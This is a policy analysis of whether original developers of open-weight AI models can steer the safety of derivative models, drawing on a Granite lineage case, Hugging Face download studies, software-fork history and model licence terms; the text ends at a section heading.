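# Can the original developers of open-weight AI models steer the safety of derivative models?

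## What a derivative model is and what steering it would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are a very long list of numbers set during training, and a fairly short program can run them. Anyone with a copy can use the model without the developer's servers, change the weights and publish the result, which others can change again. A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. A released model and all the models derived from it, directly or indirectly, form a lineage, and each step of derivation is a generation. The original developer is the organisation that trained and released the first model in the lineage.

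Original developers usually want some things about their models to last. They may want the model to keep declining harmful requests, or want nobody to use it for fraud. The developer of a closed model, which people reach only through the company's own service, can enforce these wishes and revise them at any time. The developer of an open-weight model has let strangers make the later versions. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 had a general capability score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer lag on cybersecurity.

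### Open weights and open source

Most of these models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says in *The Open Source AI Definition* that open-source weights must come with the code that produced them and information about the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the required information about training data. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that the share of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that were of models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

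The term is hard to apply to AI because the older software definition requires the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. For software that is the source code, since a compiled program is awkward to change. For AI, nobody had a clear answer at first, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied a Reddit community of people who run models on their own machines and found that some members put weights in the same category as pre-compiled software.

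That comparison is misleading about safety, though it may be right for licensing. Someone with only the weights can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so a developer that publishes the weights but keeps its data secret has given up nearly as much control over derivatives as one that publishes everything.

### How people make derivatives

Derivatives are cheap to make because the original developer has already paid for the expensive part, the initial training, and nobody who builds on the model has to repeat it. IBM, for example, trained *Granite-3.1-8B-Base*, a language model with about 8 billion weights, on 12 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), using a cluster with thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

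Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples. Hegde, Hashia and Chakraborty explain the supervised kind for developers in *Supervised fine-tuning of the open source IBM Granite model using transformers*. The examples are pairs of inputs and correct outputs for a particular task. All the weights may shift, but the model already has a general command of language, so the new data only has to redirect it. Even heavy further training takes little compute compared with the original training. IBM made the 3.1 base model by training its predecessor on about 500 billion more tokens so that it could handle longer texts, which is about 4% of the 12 trillion tokens used in the original training.

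An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones. In the common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the adapted model replaces a weight matrix W with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices. Training changes only B and A. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, as some matrices in the 8-billion-weight Granite models do. It then holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, together they hold about 262,000, one sixty-fourth as many. Adapter files are therefore much smaller. The Granite adapter in muthiahsriram's *granite-3.0-8B-lora-combined-model* takes up 99 megabytes, while IBM's full *granite-3.1-8b-instruct* model takes up 16.3 gigabytes. IBM's *Fine-tuning LoRA with Granite LLM* says readers should expect to need a GPU and a good deal of memory for this kind of work, but not extensive computing resources.

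Quantisation stores the same weights less precisely, for instance with 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model fits on a laptop. The process is mostly rounding and often involves no training. For example, bartowski's *ibm-granite_granite-3.2-8b-instruct-GGUF* includes a 2.84-gigabyte version of an 8-billion-weight Granite model.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding numbers in their existing files. A merged model has more than one parent, which complicates any rule about what a derivative should inherit from its original.

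Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It takes little compute when the student has already been through its original training, because the developer only has to generate the teacher's answers and fine-tune the student on them. Distillation also makes a derivative harder to define. Longpre and colleagues count a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B started with the weights of Meta's Llama and was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, so under this definition it derives from Llama but not from R1, however much it reasons like R1. A student that starts from random weights is not a derivative of any model under this definition.

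### One lineage, from IBM to a scheduling experiment

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps family trees of models on Hugging Face, including that of IBM's Granite 3.1, which has one base model and 146 derivatives. Eighteen of the derivatives were made directly from the base model, thirteen as quantised copies and five as fine-tunes. Only two of those eighteen, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own, and the tree extends through them to five generations in total.

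The root of the tree is probably Granite-3.1-8B-Base, whose page lists thirteen quantised versions and four fine-tunes. On that page, IBM urges people to use the model ethically and responsibly, and states that it "has not undergone any safety alignment", so it has not been trained to refuse anything.

IBM's *Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct* (2024) is a first-generation derivative. In December 2024 IBM fine-tuned the base model to follow instructions, using supervised examples, reinforcement learning and some model merging, and released the result. This time it trained with safety in mind. In the model card, the documentation page published with a model, IBM warns that unsafe answers remain possible and asks users to do their own safety testing. The licence is Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence that doesn't forbid any particular use.

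Two months later, IBM released the second generation, *granite-3.2-8b-instruct*, which adds step-by-step reasoning that the user can switch on or off. IBM tested both models on AttaQ, a set of questions written to provoke harmful answers, where a higher score means safer replies. The parent scored 85.73 and the child 85.42, so by this measure the extra training barely reduced safety. The new model's card has no safety warnings of its own and refers the reader to the parent's.

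Unsloth, a redistributor (someone who repackages and republishes other people's models), then published its own copy. Its page still presents the model as IBM's *Granite-3.2-8B-Instruct* (2025) and keeps IBM's full text, including the sentences in which "we" means IBM. There are now three generations, all with documentation written by IBM.

In the next step, tiodh trained an adapter, *granite3.2-8b-jssp-rslora*, on Unsloth's 4-bit version to schedule jobs across machines in a workshop. After one pass through the training data, the adapter found a workable schedule for 49 of 200 test problems. Its page gives the licence as CC BY-SA 4.0, a Creative Commons licence, because the scheduling dataset has that licence. The page has no safety text, but there is no sign that tiodh wanted to remove anything from the model.

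### The shape of the ecosystem

Longpre and colleagues have the best figures on how typical this is. They obtained Hugging Face's whole download history from June 2020 to August 2025, counted at most one download per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models and 97.6% of all downloads. Uploaders often fail to record where a model came from, so the researchers also took the 200 most downloaded models of every week, 2,875 in all, and paid trained annotators to record by hand which model each came from, along with other traits. This sample covers about half of all downloads.

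In it, 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation. A single round was much more common, with supervised fine-tuning alone accounting for 21% of downloads and continued pretraining (more of the original general training) for 16%. On these numbers, a safety measure that reached only the first generation would cover most downloads of derivative models.

The 7% figure may be too low for today. The sample consists of the most popular models, and later generations are more likely to fall outside it. It also goes back to 2020, when the most popular models were small and older in design, and few people quantised them. Quantised models made up 1.1% of downloads in 2023 and 12.2% in 2025. However, downloads are only a proxy for use, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, and they exclude derivatives that people keep private.

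The larger change is that, according to Longpre and colleagues, a new layer of intermediaries stands between the original developer and the user. These intermediaries convert other people's base models into convenient formats and train none of their own. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together account for over 22% of recent downloads. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community alone took 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the leading company that trains its own models. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individual users rose from 17% to 39%.

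Intermediaries redistribute IBM's Granite too. LM Studio publishes quantised copies as *granite-3.1-8b-instruct-GGUF*, with a disclaimer that the user is "solely responsible for any damage". Someone who gets Granite this way deals with LM Studio and need never open IBM's page.

### Three carriers of safety norms

A safety norm here means anything the original developer wants kept for safety reasons. It can pass to derivative models as behaviour in the weights, above all refusal behaviour, which is the trained tendency to decline harmful requests. It can also pass to them as licence terms, such as a use restriction that forbids certain applications, or as information in the model card about known failures, test results and safe use.

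These carriers can change independently. A developer can copy the weights without the card, or change the licence label without changing the weights. In the Granite line, IBM's safety training survived the second generation nearly intact, while the card was already being reduced to a cross-reference. By the time of the scheduling adapter, the card's warnings were gone and the licence label had changed. The new label did not weaken safety, because Apache 2.0 had no use restrictions. It is unknown whether the refusal behaviour survived, because tiodh's published results cover only schedules.

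Conversely, the maker of an uncensored model, a derivative whose refusal behaviour someone has deliberately removed, can leave the original licence and model card in place even though they no longer describe the model accurately. A person who fine-tunes Granite's base model, rather than the instruct version, has no refusal behaviour to remove.

A model's family name is therefore a poor guide to its safety. In IBM's AttaQ results for two models built on Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama, Meta's own instruct version scored 83.43 and the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 42.87. Most downloads also come with no use restriction to pass on to derivatives. According to Longpre and colleagues, 31% of 2025 downloads in the annotated sample went to models with no documented licence, and just under 10% went to models whose licence includes an acceptable use policy.

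### What would count as steering

The original developer steers derivatives when it deliberately affects how safe other people's versions of its model are. Mechanisms for doing this differ greatly in how far they succeed, and three questions help to compare them.

One test of a steering mechanism is whether it binds people who don't want to comply. IBM's appeal for ethical use plainly does not. Voluntary measures are still worth considering, because many makers of derivatives are simply focused on other things, and a good default may be enough for them. But developers have most reason to worry about people who want a model without refusals, and a mechanism that depends on goodwill will fail with them.

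Developers learn about many faults only after releasing a model, so it matters whether a method of steering still works then. Lee and colleagues note that open models lack an "undo button". The remaining options may be quite weak. For example, the page for Granite's base model now opens with a notice that a newer version exists, which helps people who visit the page but doesn't change the copies they have already downloaded.

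Steering may not reach the second and later generations of derivatives, because their makers can get the weights from someone other than the original developer. The maker of the scheduling adapter, for example, took the weights from Unsloth and had no need to deal with IBM. Derivatives inherit some norms through the weights, though each new round of training may weaken them. Licence terms and documentation reach later generations only if every person along the way passes them on. If four in five people passed on a norm at each step, independently of one another, about half of third-generation models would still have it, and about a third of fifth-generation ones.

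## Forks and maintainer authority in open-source software, and why they work differently for models

Open-source software projects have also let anyone copy, change and republish their work for decades. Their founders cannot stop someone from taking a copy in a different direction, but large companies still accept some project leaders' decisions year after year. The original developers of AI models might hope for similar authority among people who make derivatives, so it matters why those leaders have it.

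### Where a maintainer's authority comes from

A maintainer decides which changes enter a project's official version. Outsiders usually propose a change by copying the project on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, and editing their copy. They then send a pull request, which asks the maintainer to merge the edit into the original. GitHub calls any such copy a fork. A hard fork is one whose makers develop it separately and don't intend to rejoin the original. Hard forks are rare. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, found 15,306 among the 47 million forks on GitHub in June 2019, or about one in 3,000, not counting hard forks with almost no public following.

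A maintainer formally controls only one copy of a project. Users download that copy, send their bug reports there and know the project by its name, so anyone who starts a rival version has to persuade them to switch. Forking also used to carry a stigma. Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, say the free software movement traditionally tried to avoid forking because it splits a community and duplicates work. They cite one writer who warned that developers who fork may look like petulant children. The stigma has since faded. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 18 developers and found that they generally thought well of forks, including hard forks, which split off to develop independently.

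Contributors' labour is a more durable source of authority. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of Intel and AMD, which maintain the parts of the Linux kernel that support their own chips. Linux gets this work for free. Someone who forked Linux would have to do without it or keep copying it across as the original changed. According to *Did You Forkget It?* (2025), many forks still contain known vulnerabilities that would be easy to fix, because too few people maintain the forks.

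Zhou and colleagues interviewed a developer whose fork had over 1,500 changes of its own but still relied on the original project. "I could make it independent and stop getting their improvements," the developer said, but chose not to.

Suppose an open-source maintainer makes a decision that inconveniences a user by an amount *d* per year. The user can accept it and keep receiving the project's improvements, which are worth *u* per year. The user can also reverse the decision in a private copy and merge the improvements into that copy, which takes labour worth *m* per year, or reverse it and give up the improvements. Accepting is the best choice as long as *d* is smaller than both *m* and *u*. A maintainer can therefore impose somewhat unpopular decisions, but only while improvements keep coming and are laborious to merge into a changed copy.

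### How often forks survive and rejoin

Robles and González-Barahona studied 220 forks mentioned in the English Wikipedia in August 2011. Both projects were still active in 43.6% of cases. Only the fork survived in 29.8% and only the original in 13.8%. Both had stopped in 8.7%, and the fork had rejoined the original in 3.2%. These numbers make forks look stronger than they are, because in 44 of the 65 cases where only the fork survived, the original was already dead or at risk when it was forked. Without those 44 cases, slightly more forks failed while the original survived (30) than the reverse (21).

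Wikipedia also tends to cover projects that did well. Zhou and colleagues, who searched all of GitHub, found that the fork and the original both stayed active in at most 8.8% of cases. In 47.6% of cases, the fork outlived an original that had been active at the split, and in 43.6% the fork faded. A fork that outlived the original did not necessarily displace it, because many software projects stop for reasons unrelated to a rival.

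Most forks never become rivals to the original project. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) found that the median failed project had 400 forks on GitHub, and that hardly any forks continued the work, though any of them could have.

Hard forks and their originals also exchange few changes. In Zhou and colleagues' data, only about 16% of hard forks passed changes in either direction. Their breakdown implies that about 12% took in something from the original and 6% sent something back. The true figures are probably higher, since the method misses changes copied by hand and the researchers excluded forks that sent back 30% or more of their work. But the interviews also suggest that little is exchanged. Several fork owners wanted to keep up with the original but had not done so for a long time because the two versions had become too different. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes how fixes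 that maintainers make in the original may never reach the forks.

The work of keeping a fork up to date discourages people from leaving a software project, but it gives the maintainer little influence over those who have left. Most people who publish a derivative model are in the same position as those who have left, which limits what model developers can learn from software.

### Three forks

XFree86 drew the graphical displays on most Linux systems. In February 2004 its developers released version 4.4 under a new licence that required redistributors to credit the project. Many people considered it incompatible with the GPL, the licence of Linux, and several Linux distributors refused to ship it. A group called X.Org took the code from before the licence change and published its own version in April 2004. Most developers and users quickly moved to X.Org, as Zhou and colleagues recount,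 and work on XFree86 eventually stopped. The XFree86 maintainers still controlled the official version and the name, but this gave them little influence once the contributors and distributors had left.

The Node.js dispute ended with the fork and the original project merging. Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and in 2014 the company Joyent controlled it. Some of its main contributors were unhappy with slow releases and with one company having the final say. In December 2014 they forked the project as io.js, with a technical committee in charge, and made their first release the next month. The two sides agreed in mid-2015 to put the project under an independent foundation, and in September 2015 they released Node.js 4.0, which combined the two codebases. The fork gave the contributors bargaining power, and they got the change in governance they wanted. The prospect of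 a successful rival can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. One of Zhou and colleagues' interviewees had sent changes to a project and heard nothing for two months, until the interviewee's fork began to attract interest.

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory for speed. In March 2024 the company behind it replaced its permissive licence with terms that stopped cloud providers from freely selling Redis as a service. Within days, on 28 March, a group of companies launched a fork called Valkey under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) found that 29 people from 10 companies each made at least five changes to Valkey in its first six months, and that 18 of them had previously contributed to Redis. In May 2025 Redis added an open-source licence again, the AGPLv3, but the two projects remained separate.

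*Why Memory Components Fail* (2026) lists two forks similar to the Redis case that began within months of a licence change, OpenSearch from Elasticsearch in April 2021 and OpenTofu from Terraform in August 2023. The company behind Elasticsearch also went back to an open-source licence, in August 2024. These companies could change the terms on their own because they controlled the rights to the code. A project whose copyright belongs to thousands of separate contributors has no single owner who could do so.

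In all three cases the licence gave people the right to leave, but the fork succeeded because the people who did the work left together. Maintainers had authority, and contributors had the power to resist it, because each side needed the other's future work.

### Testing the argument on models

The software record suggests an argument that original developers could steer derivatives too:

1. Anyone may leave, for free and without permission.
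2. Staying close to the original pays, because useful changes keep arriving and users can merge them into their own copies.
3. So most users accept the maintainer's decisions, including some they dislike.

The first premise holds for models at least as well as for software. A software fork needs maintainers for as long as anyone uses it, but one person can make a fine-tuned model, and it may need no further work once it is published. The scheduling adapter in the Granite lineage, for example, needed no community.

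Nobel and colleagues argue that a true fork of an open-weight model is impossible without the training data, because developers who lack it can only adjust the existing model, not rebuild it or take it in a new direction. They write that nobody outside Meta could have used Llama 2 to build the equivalent of Llama 3. This is a good argument about who can produce a more capable successor, but it is somewhat overstated, since distillation can transfer much of a model's behaviour to another architecture. The argument matters less for safety, because the weights are enough to change a model's safety behaviour. Nobel and colleagues themselves say that a determined person can dismantle safety guardrails for less than $200.

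The argument fails at its second premise, which requires useful changes to keep arriving, because for a given set of weights they mostly don't. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) explain in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* that a developer with limited computing power has little reason to use it on improving old weights when it could train a better model. Developers do publish follow-up versions, such as IBM's Granite 3.2, but each is a separate set of weights. Someone who has already fine-tuned Granite 3.1 would have to redo that work on 3.2 to benefit from the new version.

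It also requires that people can merge the changes, and this is where code and weights differ most. When two programmers edit copies of the same program, a merging tool compares both copies with their common ancestor, line by line. If one programmer changed line 40 and the other changed line 900, the tool keeps both edits. If both changed line 40 in different ways, a person has to choose. Two fine-tunes of the same model may both change every weight, and no individual weight has a meaning that would help a person choose between them. People can still merge models by averaging their weights, but they have to test the result to find out which behaviours it kept, because they cannot tell by reading the weights.

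For the same reason, outsiders contribute little back to the original developer. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot confidently offer an improvement to a model when they can't predict how it will change the model's behaviour. Choksi and colleagues report that outside contributions to models on Hugging Face often concern documentation and seldom the model itself.

Once a developer has stopped working on a model, *u* in the earlier calculation is close to zero. A user who dislikes one of the developer's decisions, such as a refusal to write violent fiction, can reverse it without losing any future improvements. The developer therefore has almost no power to make users accept a decision they dislike, even if it inconveniences them only slightly.

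Many makers of derivatives leave the developer's safety choices alone, so the argument's conclusion may still look true of models. But they mostly do so out of indifference, and other users object to those choices. Lee and colleagues found that members of the Reddit community they studied criticised "paternalistic" safety filters and valued open-weight models partly because they could set their own standards. Members used uncensored models for purposes ranging from horror stories to erotic role-play. Lee and colleagues selected busy discussions in a community of enthusiasts, so their findings don't show what share of all users feel this way.

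Model developers also depend much less on the people who fine-tune their models than open-source projects depend on their contributors. Contributors could hurt Redis by leaving because they had been doing some of its work. Meta trained Llama with its own staff and computers, and would lose much less if the people who fine-tune Llama went elsewhere. Those people can't force a change of governance as the io.js developers did, and Meta can't get them to follow its rules by promising to merge their improvements.

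### How much of the difference is about models

Some of the contrast may come from the companies that publish models rather than from the nature of weights. In *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) compare four software projects (Linux, scikit-learn, TensorFlow and Kubernetes) with three model families (OLMo, DeepSeek and Llama). They rate licence stability as clear for all four software projects and unclear for DeepSeek and Llama. They also describe Llama's maintenance as irregular. An industry foundation provides technical governance for Kubernetes, while Meta makes the decisions about Llama and offers no public forum.

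OLMo, however, looks much more like an open-source software project. AI2, a non-profit research institute, develops it and publishes its training data and a roadmap. Tan and colleagues rate its licence as clear and its maintenance as active. So a model developer can choose to run its project openly. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they don't measure whether developers who build on OLMo follow AI2's lead.

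Openness also doesn't remove the cost of taking part. Tan and colleagues point out that a competent programmer can usually contribute to software with an ordinary computer, whereas training a modern base model takes thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Outsiders can learn from a public roadmap what AI2 will do next, but the roadmap doesn't give them the means to do it themselves or make a fine-tune any easier to merge. OLMo's users may get more say over the next OLMo, and AI2 may earn more goodwill, but neither gives AI2 power over someone who wants to change the current one.

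### What happens around models on Hugging Face

Choksi and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether models attract lasting communities. They collected the records of 1,122,334 models from 247,838 authors on Hugging Face, covering 25 May 2022 to 10 December 2024, along with every discussion comment and pull request. Only 94,997 of the models, or 8.5%, had received any comments or pull requests, which totaled 317,669.

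The 8.5% figure is less significant than it seems, because any site where publishing is free fills up with things nobody looks at. On GitHub, Zhou and colleagues found that only 1.6% of repositories had three or more stars, the site's equivalent of a "like". The two measures aren't comparable, but a low rate of attention is normal for software too. The models that did attract attention are more informative, and Choksi and colleagues describe three patterns in what happened to them.

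They call the most common one model obsolescence. Activity around a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. The researchers then took models with at least 100 days between first and last activity and lined them up by starting date. Comments and contributors peaked early, fell steeply over roughly the first 50 days and then stayed low. Among models with at least ten contributors, the larger communities declined more consistently. Nearly all those with over 100 contributors showed a moderate to strong downward trend, whereas popularity usually helps a software project last.

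Another pattern is the nomadic community, in which a group persists but moves from model to model. The main example is people who use MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. Their discussions surged around each new release, then largely stopped until the next one. Choksi and colleagues found similar movement in groups interested in image generation, finance and role-playing. They contrast this with software, where moving to a new tool can take so much work that people stay with the old one. They write that the software equivalent would be "a hostile fork occurring every 50 days".

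The remaining pattern, the persistent community, is rare. To find examples, the researchers counted the different people who took part each week and ranked models by the sum of these weekly counts. This favours steady participation over a single burst. The top models included OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech, Meta's Llama 3 8B, and Geneformer, a model of gene activity that a group of researchers maintains.

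Even in these discussions, people mostly sought help. One Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments on Whisper, mainly to answer technical questions. Much of the discussion of Llama 3 was about how to get access, because Meta required people to accept its terms and share their contact details first. A thread about rejected requests drew 53 responses, and some users directed others to copies of the weights uploaded by other people. Meta controlled the official version as fully as any maintainer could, but people who disliked its conditions got the weights elsewhere. Geneformer came closest to an ordinary software project. The maintainer replied to outsiders' requests, and outsiders made substantial technical contributions, probably because the repository holds working code as well as weights.

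Choksi and colleagues conclude that forking will probably never give a model's community the leverage it gives a software community, because people will have moved on before they can organise around a fork. They are concerned with users' power over developers, but this quick turnover also weakens developers' influence. A community that disperses after seven weeks has little time to form norms about how to treat a model's safeguards, or to notice when someone ignores them.

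The study is limited to one site, and Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that much collaboration happens on Discord and Reddit. It also measures conversation, and people can keep using a model that nobody discusses. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, was still getting about 6 million downloads a month in late January 2026. This is a problem for a developer who wants to correct a fault, because many people may be using an old model while few are paying attention to its page.

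The projects that the Reddit community sustains for years are tools rather than models. Lee and colleagues found that members put lasting effort into software such as llama.cpp, which runs many families of models on ordinary computers, and into GGUF, a common file format for them. Forking works for these tools much as it does for other open-source software. When updates kept breaking older model files, members complained to the maintainers and supported GGUF as a stable standard. One member forked llama.cpp to make a more stable version called KoboldCpp. The maintainers of these tools have real authority over how people run models, but they generally did not train the models, and a file format does not affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

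### Influence through the next release

The nomadic pattern could also help the original developer steer safety. If users abandon each model within weeks and gather around the next, the developer gets a new chance to influence derivatives with every release. It doesn't need to update old derivatives, because people will soon replace them with derivatives of the new model. Few others can afford to train a base model, so many derivative makers have to wait for the developer's next one. Nobel and colleagues say that Meta has a monopoly on Llama's successors for as long as it keeps the training data secret.

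This influence is probably the nearest thing a model developer has to maintainer authority. The developer decides what data goes into the new model, how it responds to harmful requests before anyone modifies it, and what the licence and model card contain. Everyone who builds on the new model starts from those choices, whether or not they care about safety. The developer can also correct known faults in the next model, and people who switch to it will get the corrections without having to look for them.

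However, people who left the old model's refusals intact gain no advantage when a new model is released. In software, the more a user has changed the original code, the more work it takes to merge the next improvement. With models, someone who stripped the refusals from the last release can download the next on the same terms as everyone else. They have to strip the refusals again, but if that costs less than $200, it won't deter many people who care about doing it.

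New releases also leave the old models available. Someone who prefers an earlier version, perhaps because its safeguards were weaker, can keep using it and publishing derivatives of it. The earlier version will fall behind in capability, which gives most users a reason to switch, but it will still be good enough for some kinds of misuse, such as writing fraudulent emails.

The followers also don't necessarily return to the same developer. Tools like llama.cpp make it easy to switch to a rival's model, so a developer that tightens its safeguards in ways users dislike may lose those users. Users can also press developers to loosen safeguards. Lee and colleagues describe a discussion in which members' requests for a future version of Gemma, Google's open-weight family, included looser content filters. Developers can resist such requests, and a clear lead in capability would make resisting easier.

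Sometimes the community gathers around an intermediary instead. Among users of SillyTavern, a program for role-playing with language models, Choksi and colleagues found that much of the activity followed the releases of one person, who posted easy-to-use quantised versions of sexually explicit chatbots. The developers of the underlying models may still have shaped what these chatbots could do, but this person chose which derivatives the community saw.

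Finally, this kind of influence lasts only as long as the developer keeps publishing weights. Tan and colleagues cite an April 2026 report that Llama 4 would be the last Llama model, as Meta turned towards closed models. If that holds, Meta can't use a next release to influence the people who build on Llama, and they can keep modifying the models it has already published.

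## Whether a licence can bind the makers and users of derivatives

A licence might work where a maintainer's authority fails, because a court can enforce it against people who gain nothing by cooperating. Copyleft software licences are an encouraging precedent. Since the 1980s, they have required people who distribute modified versions to use the same licence, and this requirement has lasted through many generations of modified code. A developer might hope to attach a safety norm to a model in the same way.

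### How copyleft travels with code

Copyleft depends on copyright. The author of a program has the exclusive right to copy, modify and distribute it, so everyone else needs permission. The GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence, gives everyone that permission on certain conditions. Whoever distributes a modified version must license all of it under the GPL and provide the source code.

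Suppose Ann publishes a program under the GPL, Ben modifies it, and Cara gets a copy from Ben. Ben's version still contains Ann's code, and under the GPL Cara's permission to use that code comes directly from Ann, even though the two have never dealt with each other. If Cara sells a version without the source code, she is copying Ann's work without permission, and Ann can sue her without having a contract with her.

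The leading American case on such breaches is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), which concerned software for model railways. Robert Jacobsen's project let people modify and distribute its files if they kept the credits and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product and did neither. A district court refused to order the company to stop because it regarded the licence terms as promises, so breaking them was at most a breach of contract. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed and held that the terms were conditions of the permission, so anyone who ignored them was infringing copyright.

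The difference matters because contract damages usually compensate for lost money, and someone who gives software away has rarely lost any. A copyright owner can also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop. But Jacobsen's conditions covered how people copied and distributed the files, which copyright already controls, so the court did not have to decide whether an author can forbid people to use a program for a particular purpose.

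### Why open-source licences don't restrict use

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source licence may not stop anyone from using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. One practical reason is that a typical program combines components by many authors. If each author banned the uses they disapproved of, users would have to interpret and obey all the bans at once.

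The JSON licence is often cited as a warning about licences that restrict use. Douglas Crockford, who popularised the JSON data format, took the permissive MIT licence and added one sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, and the Free Software Foundation both classed the new licence as non-free. Google's code-hosting site turned away a project that used it, and in 2016 the Apache Software Foundation barred its projects from including code under it. Crockford used to tell audiences that IBM had asked for an exemption, and that he had given IBM and its customers permission to use the software for evil. Other programmers wrote replacements for the affected code, and in 2022 the maintainers of the main Java version dropped the clause. The clause had made a lot of work for law-abiding users, and there is no sign that it prevented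 any harmful use.

### The terms of four kinds of model licence

Model developers can choose a permissive licence, which follows this tradition, or a licence that breaks with it. Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences that come from software. OpenMDW is a newer one that the Linux Foundation wrote for models, and it grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law together. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative and affirmed that it doesn't discriminate between fields of use. White (2025), in *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*, points out that OpenMDW also has no copyleft rule, so the maker of a derivative can release it under different terms.

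Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) let people use and modify a model freely except for a list of forbidden uses. The image generator Stable Diffusion has one, and DeepSeek's first model licence has similar terms. The copy of DeepSeek's licence in ScanCode LicenseDB contains a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement that covers it. This amounts to copyleft for the restrictions alone, since the rest of the licence can change.

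Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) instead incorporates a separate acceptable use policy and requires distributors to supply a copy of the agreement. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, combine a separate policy with a flow-down clause much like DeepSeek's. They cover only Gemma models earlier than Gemma 4.

| Licence | Use restrictions | What distributors must pass on | Naming duty | Termination |
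|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | None | Licence text and notices, with changed files marked | None | Patent rights end if the user sues over patents in the work |
| MIT | None | Licence text and copyright notice | None | No clause |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | None | Licence text and notices of origin | None | All rights end if the user sues over patents or copyright in the model |
| RAIL (Stable Diffusion) | A list of harmful uses | The restrictions as an enforceable provision, and the licence text | None | Developer may restrict use |
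| Llama 4 | Meta's policy and applicable law | The agreement and a notice file | Display "Built with Llama"; names of derivatives start with "Llama" | Meta may terminate for any breach; the user must then delete the model |
| Gemma before version 4 | Google's policy and applicable law | The restrictions as an enforceable provision, the terms and a notice file | None | Google may terminate for any breach; the user must then delete the model and derivatives |

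The Llama and Gemma terms cover the removal of safeguards as well as harmful use. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids deliberately circumventing or removing safety measures, and Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids attempts to override or circumvent safety filters. The maker of an uncensored Llama therefore probably breaches the licence even if nobody uses the model to do harm.

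Second, Google reserves the right to update its policy, and Meta's policy refers readers to the latest version online. In principle, a developer can therefore add a restriction after release, even though it can no longer change what it trained into the weights. But a court might not hold people to a change they never heard about.

### What the newest releases use

Several of the largest developers have recently dropped use restrictions. DeepSeek moved its V3 model to the MIT licence in March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025). Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 and praises the licence's "well-understood terms" in *Gemma 4* (2026). NVIDIA used to write its own licences and now uses OpenMDW-1.1 for 19 models, by Dolan's count.

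Restrictions were already uncommon. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licences, and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy mentioned in their licence or model card. The 21.2% includes Gemma models from before the switch to Apache 2.0.

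Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has added restrictions, but they protect its revenue and name. The licence on its *Kimi-K3* page, published with the weights in July 2026, requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement if they and their affiliates take in over $20 million in a year. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". People may otherwise use the model for anything legal. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for the earlier K2 had only the display requirement.

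Corporate users' dislike of legal uncertainty probably explains much of this. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, complains in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that custom licences often contain elaborate use restrictions that are well intended but "difficult to interpret". Lawyers for business users object to uncertainty in permissive licences too. In *For Approval*, Chestek objected to OpenMDW-1.1 because a company that built on a model could lose its rights "at the licensor's whim". A developer that wants its model to become a standard therefore has good commercial reasons to leave safety terms out.

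### Permissive licences with a separate policy

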